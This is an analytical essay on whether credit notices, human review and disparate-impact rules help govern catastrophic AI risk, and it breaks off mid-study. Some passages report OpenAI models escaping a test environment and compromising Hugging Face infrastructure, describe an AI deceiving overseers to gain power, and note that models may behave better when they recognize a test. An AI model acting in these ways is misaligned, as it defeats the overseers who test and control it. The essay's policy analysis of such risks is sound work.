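# Do safeguards for individual automated decisions help govern catastrophic AI risk?

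## The safeguards, the catastrophic risks and the disputed claim

Software now makes or largely shapes many decisions about individuals, such as whether a bank grants a loan or an employer rejects a job application. Lawmakers have attached three safeguards to these individual automated decisions. The first is explanation, which means the decision-maker must give the affected person the reasons for the decision. The second is contestation, which means disputing the decision, or the data behind it, and having a person review it. The third is rules on disparate impact, which apply when a seemingly neutral rule or tool disadvantages a protected group, such as women or a racial minority, whatever its designers intended.

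Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, vast damage or a lasting loss of human control. Some writers hold that governments will be better prepared for it if they first build safeguards for individual decisions. Others reply that these safeguards use up attention and political support that catastrophic risks need. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain that the media describe both bills on biased decisions and bills on rogue AI as "AI legislation".

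Whether the safeguards achieve their own purpose is a separate question from whether any part of them helps govern catastrophic risk. A credit notice could serve borrowers well without helping to control a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time). A bias rule could fail to protect job applicants, yet a safety regulator could later hire the auditors trained under it.

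### What a rejected applicant receives

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan and the bank's scoring software gives her too few points. US law requires the bank to send her an adverse action notice, which gives a lender's reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the federal rules, and *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on them, gives the bank 30 days from the completed application to tell her its decision. The bank must disclose the principal reasons, which must describe factors that the software actually scored. The CFPB does not set a number of reasons but warns that more than four are unlikely to help.

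A scoring system adds up points for many facts, so the bank needs a way to identify which ones led to the rejection. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people whose total scores were at or slightly above the pass mark. If those people averaged 30 points for length of residence and she got 10, she fell 20 short. If she also fell 12 short on existing debts and 2 short on income, the bank lists residence and debts first in her letter. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt her, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short or how much longer she would have had to stay at one address.

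American credit law lets her contest the data, which is only part of what contestation can mean. If the bank relied on a credit report, then according to the CFPB it must also give her the credit score it used, the key factors behind the score and the contact details of the credit bureau that supplied the report. She has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report. The Federal Trade Commission advises people in her position to dispute any mistakes they find, such as a default that belongs to someone with a similar name. None of this obliges the bank to have a person look at her application again.

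She cannot tell from the letter or the credit report whether the software disadvantages women, because that depends on what happened to the other applicants. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the bank approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

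The best-known threshold for this ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, published it in guidelines that still use the text of EEOC (1978). Enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact, which the guidelines call "adverse impact". Hiring 40 women and 50 men would give a ratio of exactly 0.8, and hiring one woman fewer would lower it to 0.78.

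It is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. An employer who picks 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.6, but picking one more woman would raise it to 0.8. An employer can still keep a test that falls below the line by validating it, for example by showing that scores correlate with job performance. The bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software use the same ratio to measure how a tool's results differ between groups.

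Federal protection against disparate impact shrank in 2026. Credit rules had contained an "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The CFPB removed it in a rule effective July 21, which Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes as a reversal after nearly 50 years. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes that the rule does not change the Fair Housing Act or state laws. A mortgage applicant therefore keeps a federal protection that the woman with the car loan has lost, although state law still protects her if she lives in a state such as California or Massachusetts.

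Hiring law is moving the same way. On June 9, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of the job discrimination statute. The EEOC has since submitted a proposal to rescind the guidelines for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers may still face disparate-impact claims without the guidelines, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026).

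### Catastrophic and systemic risks

Catastrophic AI harms have little in common with a refused loan. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) discuss events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and call a catastrophe existential if humanity could not recover from it. Their example of misuse is a terrorist who uses an AI system to help design and spread a deadly pathogen. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-discovery system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, the system generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

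An accident could happen in automated warfare, where an error sets off an exchange of attacks that escalates before anyone can step in. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a flawed goal, perhaps deceiving its overseers and gaining power, and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a similar incident on a smaller scale, in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

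Systemic risk is a wider term that covers any risk that spreads across a whole market or society. If most lenders in a country bought the same flawed scoring model, thousands of refusals that looked like separate mistakes would have one cause. That harm would be systemic but far from catastrophic. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the term more narrowly, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) applies the word "systemic" to regulation, and calls for rules on the technology itself, including the research and development stages, in addition to rules on particular uses.

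### The claim that early rules lay the groundwork

*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) is the clearest source for the idea that regulating immediate harms "can lay the groundwork" for regulating more advanced AI. It argues that lawmakers can amend an existing law instead of writing a new one. A government that screens models for present harms before release may also spot dangerous ones. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behavior, can check for toxic output and also reveal how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains.

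Their longer article adds that lawsuits can draw public attention to a malfunctioning system before the damage spreads. It also argues that people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction would form a larger political coalition together than either group could alone.

Screening and red teaming have little in common with the adverse action notice a rejected borrower gets, because they act on a model before the public uses it, while the notice follows a decision about one person. Arbel and colleagues welcome specific laws against AI discrimination but call individualized approaches "brittle and porous" when used alone. Their examples of groundwork come mostly from regulation of the technology itself, so extending the argument to credit notices and the four-fifths rule requires separate evidence.

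The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their overview, makes a more modest case in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. It lists three proposals that the center expects to help with both kinds of harm: legal liability for harm that AI systems cause, closer regulatory scrutiny of how companies develop them, and human oversight of automated systems. The center expects each of the three to reduce algorithmic bias, but only human oversight looks much like one of the safeguards for individual decisions, since a person who can override a system's decision does part of what contestation calls for. Even then, the system's operator holds that power, and the applicant may have no right to invoke it.

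A deeper connection may lie in the causes of harm. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay in TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023) argue that present-day discrimination and a future loss of control share two causes. Developers do not know how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards those who deploy systems before checking them. They cite a health care algorithm whose designers wanted to allocate care by need but used past spending to estimate it. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. A badly chosen goal could do much more damage in a far more capable system.

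Brauner and Chan propose four remedies: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety research. Audits are the closest to existing bias rules. Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan suggest that they could also catch a system subverting human control. This is a prediction, and Brauner and Chan concede that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk. The other statements of the claim are also predictions about what early rules can or might do, and the history of a rule that did it would make the case for them much stronger.

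### The claim that one problem crowds out the other

Diversion is the loss of attention, money, staff or political support for one problem because another takes them. People usually allege that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI does now. Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for a 2023 statement on extinction risk, heard this concern about it more than any other. Arbel and colleagues cite a *Nature* editorial that made the same argument. The opposite allegation is that work on present harms, such as requiring credit notices and writing bias rules, crowds out work on catastrophic risk. Researchers have studied this claim less, but it is the one at issue here because the dispute is over what happens when governments build the safeguards first.

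Arbel and colleagues reject the premise behind both allegations. They point out that a legislature can pass one law on AI discrimination and another on self-improving AI. But counts of bills don't show whether committees, agencies and campaign groups with limited staff actually do both. Better evidence of a trade-off would be a sponsor who dropped a frontier bill to save a discrimination bill, or an agency that moved its few technical experts from one task to the other.

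Transfer and diversion can also happen together. A fight over a hiring law might delay a state's frontier AI law by two years, and the state might then borrow a definition from the hiring law for the frontier law.

### What would count as evidence of transfer

In this debate, transfer means taking something built for individual decisions and reusing it for catastrophic risk. The thing reused could be a tool, an institution, a legal rule or a coalition, and the reuse of each would leave different evidence.

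For tools such as audit methods and techniques for explaining a model's output, the evidence would be shared code or test procedures, or a safety team that took its method from earlier work on bias. Similarity between two methods is not enough, because the later one may have come from another field. Red teaming, for example, was standard practice in the military and in computer security long before developers used it on chatbots. If frontier developers took it from those fields, they would have had it without any law on hiring or credit.

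The institutional evidence for the claim would be an agency, court or auditing profession that began with individual automated decisions and later gained and used powers over frontier models. Its staff and budget matter more than its name. To test the claim, it should be compared with a frontier office that a government set up from scratch. If the new office was working as soon and as well, the older institution added little.

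Legal rules are the easiest to trace because statutes are public. An amendment that extends an existing law on automated decisions to catastrophic risk would be what Tokson and colleagues predict. Shared wording is weaker evidence, since a drafter can easily copy a definition from any statute. Stronger evidence would be that places with the earlier law passed frontier rules sooner than similar places without it, or passed better ones. The earlier law must also still exist to be amended, and the credit rules of 2026 show that a protection can disappear after half a century.

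The effect of safeguards on coalitions is the hardest to separate from what would have happened anyway. Arbel and colleagues draw an analogy with climate change, where a public that recognizes the long-term risks is also likely to recognize the immediate harms, and vice versa. But legislators who favor regulation in general would vote for both a hiring bill and a frontier bill, even if neither bill influenced the other. A persuasive case would be a group that organized around hiring or credit, had no earlier interest in catastrophic risk, and then supplied votes or pressure that a frontier bill needed to pass.

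## Theoretical reasons for and against transfer

A safeguard is easier to reuse when the new problem resembles the old one. Refused loans and AI catastrophes differ in five ways that affect what a regulator can do about them.

| Point of comparison | Individual automated decisions | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every day, at many lenders and employers | No case so far |
| Identifiable victim | Yes, the applicant | Nobody in particular before the event, perhaps whole populations after it |
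| Reversibility | Often, since the lender can reconsider or pay compensation | None for deaths or a lasting loss of control |
| Traceable cause | Often, if the lender kept its records | Harder when several developers, users and systems contribute |
| Countable outcomes | Approvals and refusals for each group | Only test results and near misses |

There are exceptions on both sides. A woman who loses a job to a faulty screening tool may never learn of it, and she cannot get back the years she would have worked there. A terrorist who got help from a chatbot might leave a complete log of the conversation. The difference in the number of cases matters most for disparate-impact rules, which rely on comparing many outcomes.

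### What counting can and cannot show

Take the bank that approves 50% of men and 40% of women. The impact ratio is 0.8 however many people apply, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on the number. A standard test divides the gap between the two rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. With n people in each group and an overall approval rate of 45%, the calculation is

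z = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ √(0.45 × 0.55 × 2/n).

For 100 men and 100 women, z is about 1.4. A bank that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap this large about one time in six, so an auditor could not rule out chance. For 1,000 of each, z is about 4.5, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 times. The usual threshold is 1.96, which the bank would reach with about 190 applicants per group. A result above the threshold doesn't show what caused the gap, but it gives the auditor reason to look for a cause other than chance.

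Nobody can run this test on an event that has never happened. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is p each year and the years are independent, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is about 3/n for large n. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only an annual risk above about 26%. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 comparable years without one.

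Pooling developers' safety records doesn't help much. A hundred companies that each operate safely for 30 years would supply 3,000 company-years, but these would bound only the risk per company. If each company had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that at least one would do so would still be nearly 10% a year. The years also aren't comparable, because the models keep getting more capable.

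A better option is to test for precursors, events that would probably come before a catastrophe. One occurred when OpenAI's models got out of their test environment. Testers can try to provoke an escape, or ask for help with a pathogen, thousands of times, which gives them a large sample. But 3,000 trials without an escape only bound the escape rate at about 1 in 1,000 per trial. If people run the model a million times a day under similar conditions, that bound allows up to about 1,000 escapes a day. Estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires the probability that an escape leads to one, and there are no data on that. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test.

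Precursor tests are much better at revealing danger than at proving safety, since one working recipe for a pathogen is enough to show that a model can produce it. Bias auditors could bring useful skills to this work, such as sampling and keeping comparable records. But in a hiring audit they count the harm itself, whereas an escape from a test environment is a proxy for harm. Experience with hiring data doesn't help them judge how good that proxy is.

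### Rules before harm and liability after it

A government can require precautions in advance, or it can deter harm by making whoever causes it pay afterwards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations in choosing between them: whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

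In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the second and third of these into a formula. A firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm that faces only liability minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where q is the chance that somebody sues and y is the firm's assets. The firm takes too little care if q is below 1 or if y is below h.

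Liability does little to deter a bank from wrongly refusing a loan mainly because q, the chance of a lawsuit, is low. The bank can easily pay for one applicant's loss, but an applicant who doesn't know why she was refused has little basis for a lawsuit. An adverse action notice raises q by telling her the reasons. For a catastrophe, the main problem is that y, the developer's assets, is far smaller than the harm. A developer with $10 billion in assets that runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of doing $1 trillion in damage creates an expected harm of $1 billion, but it expects to pay only $10 million even if its victims are certain to sue. If the chance of a lawsuit were one half, it would expect to pay $5 million. A disclosure rule that doubled that chance would raise its expected payment by $5 million, or 0.5% of the expected harm.

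*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million. The utility can never pay more than it owns, so it may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Insurance only partly solves this. Someone with $30,000 who might do $100,000 of harm would spend 70% of the premium for full cover on losses he would never have to pay himself, so he may buy less cover or none. If he does buy full cover and the insurer can't observe his precautions, he may take even less care.

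Liability works better under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing. But the developer in the example would still not spend $200 million on due care to avoid an expected bill of $10 million. The Center for AI Safety's expectation that liability would help with both present and future harms is therefore least well supported for the largest harms.

Regulation is also imperfect in Shavell's model, because the regulator knows less than the firms do and sets one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Combining regulation with liability is usually best, since liability can push the more dangerous firms to exceed the standard. But when a firm's assets are small enough relative to the harm, liability adds nothing to the standard. By this reasoning, a bias audit that an employer must complete before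 using a tool is a more promising model for rules on frontier AI than a notice sent after a refusal.

### Harm to individuals and harm to society

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from European law. Her example is a facial recognition system biased against people of color. Each person it discriminates against suffers individual harm, and the sum of those harms is collective harm. Societal harm is separate, because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats people equally.

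Much of European law relies on individuals to challenge an automated decision system. Smuha argues that they often don't because they may not know that it harmed them, the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, or they may have consented in exchange for a service. Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from the actions of many organizations, none of which looks responsible alone. She recommends borrowing from environmental law, which requires impact assessments before a project starts, has a public agency monitor conditions, and lets people challenge official decisions without proving a personal injury.

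Smuha writes about equality, democracy and the rule of law, and her account only partly fits catastrophes. The victims of an engineered pathogen would know that they were ill, and their losses would be large. But a system that waits for complaints would still fail, because nobody has an injury to complain about before the pathogen is released. The remedy in this case comes from environmental law, and a government could adopt it without first regulating loans or hiring.

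Individual protections also have not expanded by themselves to cover societal harms. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency Kommerskollegium, argues that EU rules still focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

### Reasons to expect transfer

The two problems may still share causes. Brauner and Chan argued that badly chosen goals and competition contribute to both, and opacity may too. Herbosch explains in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* that a machine-learning system may perform millions or billions of computations to reach an output, following statistical patterns that no programmer wrote down. Its developers often can't predict or explain the output, and doing so gets harder as systems become more autonomous. This makes it hard for a rejected applicant to prove discrimination and for a safety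 regulator to judge what a frontier model will do.

Herbosch proposes documentation duties for both problems. If developers must record how their systems performed and what they did to improve them, plaintiffs get evidence and regulators get early information about new capabilities, at a fairly low cost. Herbosch finds such duties in the EU's rules for general-purpose models and in frontier AI laws in California and New York. Those provisions apply directly to general models. They make it plausible that one kind of rule suits both problems, but they don't show that lawmakers took the idea from rules on credit or hiring.

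Oversight is weak in both fields partly because governments lack experience, and an agency could gain some by starting with ordinary decisions. Its staff would learn which records to demand, how to read a technical report and how companies evade a definition. China's regulators may have learned this way, since they wrote rules for recommendation algorithms before rules for generative AI. Lessons that depend on outcomes would be harder to reuse. An agency can change a credit notice and find out within a year or two whether borrowers correct more errors, but it can't find out this way whether a rule for frontier AI prevented a catastrophe.

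Transfer can also come through cooperation between political groups, even if they disagree about which risk matters more. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about principles still agree on a practice, as governments did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They think AI policy meets both conditions, because its institutions and public image are still flexible but will harden. They also point out that existing rules, though rarely ideal for a new problem, are often quicker to use than new ones.

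Their historical cases suggest that unity helps. A public quarrel in 2003 split the field of nanotechnology, which they consider a missed opportunity to promote responsible development. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems focused on concrete shared goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. But those scientists wanted the same treaty, while groups concerned with hiring and groups concerned with extinction may want different laws.

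Stix and Maas suggest four areas for agreement: norms for publishing research, military AI, disinformation, and protection from opaque systems that shape people's behavior. Credit notices and hiring audits are not on the list. They also warn that such an agreement can break down without notice because nobody has settled its limits. For example, an alliance for AI audits might last until its members had to decide whether auditors should test AI systems for bias or for whether they help with weapons.

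### Reasons to doubt it

The main objection to reusing the tools is that they suited a kind of AI that is no longer the most powerful. Some laws require an algorithmic impact assessment, a written study of the harm a system might do, before a business uses the system. In Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the policy writer Dean Ball traces the idea to the mid-2010s, when a typical system did one job. A bank that trained a model on its old loan records had good reason to check whether those records reflected past discrimination. But a business can use a language model for almost anything, from answering customers to writing invoices, and under some laws each use might need its own assessment.

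A later post, Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, illustrates this with an imaginary dentist who asks a model to help with paperwork. Within a minute, the model has also designed a new pricing system for her practice. Because the prices could affect some groups more than others, she must write an assessment that states the model's purpose and intended uses. She doesn't know what the model can do, and she can't use it to find out until she has written the assessment. Ball expects such rules to slow the adoption of AI and discourage employees from experimenting. One reader replied that a dentist who doesn't understand a system shouldn't let it redesign her practice.

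Ball objects to poor fit and lost productivity, and he doesn't claim that assessments divert effort from catastrophic risk. But his example shows what a transfer would have to change. A dentist can't discover whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but its developer can test for that once, before release. The duty would have to fall on the developer instead of the user, and the assessment would have to cover the model's capabilities instead of a particular use. The principle of checking first would carry over, but little of the procedure would. Ball also wants lawmakers to exempt general models from these laws, which would leave less for a later frontier law to amend.

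Regulators could also carry over bad habits from these safeguards. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to AI rules by completing the paperwork while the harm moves elsewhere, which gives regulators a false sense of control. Paz's argument is theoretical and offers no data, but a regulator that had learned to accept a completed form as proof of fairness would be badly prepared to judge a frontier model.

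Legislative time is also limited. The Texas legislature, for instance, holds a regular session of 140 days every two years. Suppose a committee needs ten weeks for a hiring bill and twelve for a frontier bill, and that work on the first saves three weeks on the second. If the committee starts with the hiring bill, it finishes the frontier bill after 19 weeks instead of 12. It would finish the frontier bill sooner this way only if work on the hiring bill saved more than the ten weeks it took. This assumes that the same people must handle the bills one at a time. If separate committees handle them, or if the frontier bill had no chance of passing that year, there is no delay. The earlier work could also lead to a better frontier law, which may be worth the wait.

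### The distraction argument in reverse

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the more familiar diversion claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, with two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation;
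- it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
- it leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

For each effect, they consider whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it and whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs may exist. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The reversed argument would be that safeguards for individual decisions have four corresponding effects and so distract from catastrophic risk.

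Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and they attribute the rise to ChatGPT rather than fear of extinction. Safeguards for individual decisions have a clearer effect on investment, since a law that requires bias audits creates paying customers for auditors. But the money comes from employers, who probably wouldn't have spent it on frontier safety otherwise. Competition for skilled staff is more likely than competition for money, because someone who audits hiring tools all week can't test frontier models during that time.

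The premise about executives is weak in both directions. Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the power and money they already had. In the other direction, the dominant group might be the compliance consultants, lawyers and lobbyists who Ball suspects are driving the bias bills. Even if he is right, their influence over a hiring bill would not obviously keep other experts out of a hearing on frontier models.

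The reversed argument has stronger support on how companies frame the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer it toward the future. They cite Google's chief executive, who called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" after Google had taken the feature offline. His focus on present harm fits the reversed premise, but concern for the brand is enough to explain it, without any influence from laws on credit or hiring.

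Politicians' behavior also fits the reversed premise better. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. His reasons included the burden on companies, the danger to innovation, and the bill's neglect of smaller, specialized models. The last reason shows concern about other AI systems counting against a frontier bill. But deepfake laws are not safeguards for individual decisions, nothing suggests that they caused the veto, and California enacted a frontier law the next year.

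Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not a fixed quantity. They say extinction is such a broad subject that people who consider it also start to think about many other ways AI could do harm. This argument is less convincing in the other direction, because a credit notice concerns one borrower and gives her little reason to think about pathogens. Experiments on attention can test that better than argument can. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some measures serve only one goal. For example, removing biased or toxic material from training data might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. A developer with a fixed safety budget would then have to choose how much to spend on each goal.

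## Experiments on explanations and human review

Explanation depends on a refused borrower being able to use the reasons in her notice, and contestation depends on a human reviewer catching the mistakes in a software recommendation. Researchers can test both assumptions. If either fails in lending and hiring, where cases are common and familiar, that safeguard is a weak model for harder cases.

### How a complex model's refusal becomes a list of reasons

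Comparing points factor by factor works only if each fact is worth a fixed number of points, and in many machine-learning models no fact is. For example, the effect of a short stay at one address may depend on how much the applicant owes. Lenders therefore use feature attribution, which estimates how much each fact, or feature, contributed to the result.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that two attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, are common in lending. LIME runs many altered copies of a loan application through the model, fits a weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as importance scores. SHAP calculates its scores using a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff among the players who earned it.

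Suppose a typical applicant scores 70 and the woman who wants a car loan scores 30. With her debts but a typical time at one address, she would score 50. With her short time at one address but typical debts, she would score 60. SHAP replaces the typical values with hers one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the drop in score for each factor. If her debts go in first, they lower the score by 20 points, and her time at one address then lowers it by another 20. If her time at one address goes in first, it lowers the score by 10 points, and her debts then lower it by 30. The average drop is 25 points for debts and 15 for time at one address, which add up to the 40 points between her and the typical applicant. The bank lists debts first because their average drop is larger.

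A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. To find one, a program searches for altered applications that the model would approve and picks the one closest to the original, excluding impossible changes such as becoming younger. If the pass mark is 55, cutting the applicant's debts to the typical level would raise her score to 60 and get her the loan. A longer stay at her address would raise it only to 50, so the bank would still refuse her, even though her short residence was one of the reasons for the refusal.

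### Different methods, different reasons

The bank's choice of method can change the letter. Suppose the model applies one flat penalty to anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, and hers are at 60%. Methods that measure the effect of a tiny change would give debts no weight, because she would get the same penalty at 59%. A comparison with a typical applicant would give debts a lot of weight, and both results would be correct because the methods measure different things.

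Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such conflicts arise. They applied six explanation methods to the same predictions and compared which facts each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each fact counted for or against the result. One model used seven facts to predict whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. For a number of defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked those facts in broadly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger in a set of 1,000 German loan applications with 20 facts each, perhaps because more facts allow more rankings.

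Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction at work. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted toward the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The team then showed conflicting explanations to about 25 practitioners and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

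Tests of which explanation is more faithful to a lender's model can also conflict. One common test keeps only the facts listed in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same result. Another removes those facts and checks whether the result changes. If high debts and a recent default would each be enough for a refusal, a notice that lists only the debts does well on the first test and badly on the second, because the default alone still leads to a refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

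They argue that the purpose of the explanation should decide which test to use. They applied this to a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in its notices, and found that the purpose of the notices justified some of the bank's choices but left others open. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that the methods agree more often. That could make notices more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

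### True reasons that don't help

Cheon and colleagues estimated how often a notice would tell a borrower about something they could change to reverse a loan refusal. They trained models on three public sets of loan data, used the explanation methods SHAP and LIME to list the four most important features for each refusal, and checked by computer whether changing any one of those features could reverse it. For a fairly simple model trained on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no feature that could reverse the refusal if changed on its own.

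The attribution methods caused only some of these failures. In the same data, 22.2% of the refused applicants could not have reversed the decision by any change, and another 36.8% would have had to change two or more features together. Even a perfect method for picking single features would therefore not have helped 59% of them. Among the other 41%, SHAP listed a useful feature for just over half and LIME for fewer than one in five. The figures also vary with the data, and in a larger set of about 120,000 borrowers, 46.8% of SHAP lists contained no useful feature.

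A notice that names a useful feature can still mislead applicants if it doesn't say how much to change it. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66% but not at 55%, so paying off too much debt could have led to another denial.

Language models now write some explanations, and they make a related mistake. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. A small model correctly wrote that the assets were over the limit but left out the home. A family that acted on this explanation and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

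Arunkumar V collected 17,859 explanations of refusals that had more than one reason. Each explanation stated at least one true reason in full, but in 37% of them, changing everything the explanation mentioned would still have left the applicant refused. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI did far better than the small models, mentioning enough to reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of such cases. Asking a weaker model to list every rule that applied also helped. Better software could therefore remove much of this problem where the rules are written down, as they were in the prompts, but a lender's scoring model has no readable list of rules to give to a language model.

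These are calculations about models, and no borrowers read the letters. They also cover only one purpose of a notice, since a reason that a borrower can't act on may still help her spot an error in her file or suspect discrimination.

### What people do with information about their credit

Some studies ask people for their opinion of an explanation. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gave participants fictional loan decisions and asked which of two pieces of feedback was more useful to the customer. In one decision, the bank rejects a 57-year-old woman. The shorter feedback says that asking for a much smaller loan would not have helped, and the longer feedback adds that this is because of her age. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants rated direct instructions as easier to act on than counterfactual explanations. Such opinions can help a bank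 write a clearer letter, but a borrower may find a letter useful and still not act on it.

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) reports a field experiment that measured the behavior of 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student lender. About 90%, chosen at random, got quarterly emails saying their updated FICO credit score was ready to view. The rest got no emails but could see the same web page, which showed the score and two "reason codes", such as a short credit history or accounts with late payments. Lenders give refused borrowers much the same kind of information.

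After a year, the emails had raised the share of borrowers who viewed the page by about 8 percentage points. In the group without emails, 17.5% had an account at least 30 days late, and that share was 0.7 percentage points lower in the group with emails. Average credit scores rose by 0.7 points, from a base of 676.

Most people who got the emails never looked at the page, so the average effects are small. Dividing them by the 8-percentage-point rise in viewing gives much larger effects for the people who looked because of the emails. The share with a late account fell by about 9 percentage points, and credit scores rose by about 8 points. This assumes that the emails worked only by getting people to view the page. If an email from a lender also reminded people to pay their bills, the effect of viewing was smaller. The effect on late payments faded after 15 months and was no longer statistically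 significant after two years, while the gain in scores largely lasted.

The reasons may have contributed little to this. Homonoff and colleagues could not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the score, but late payments also fell among borrowers whose reason codes gave them nothing to act on. Among the 3,511 borrowers who answered a survey, those who got the emails were 7 percentage points more likely to know roughly what their score was. They were no better at telling good credit habits from bad ones, which most borrowers could already do. The participants already had loans and were 25 years old on average. Someone a bank has just refused may be more motivated to change, or may have less money to do it with. The experiment is good evidence that a personal score can change behavior a little, but much weaker evidence that a list of reasons can.

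### People who review AI advice

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, partly to prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight has this effect. They first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate game, decided how much of a loan to repay.

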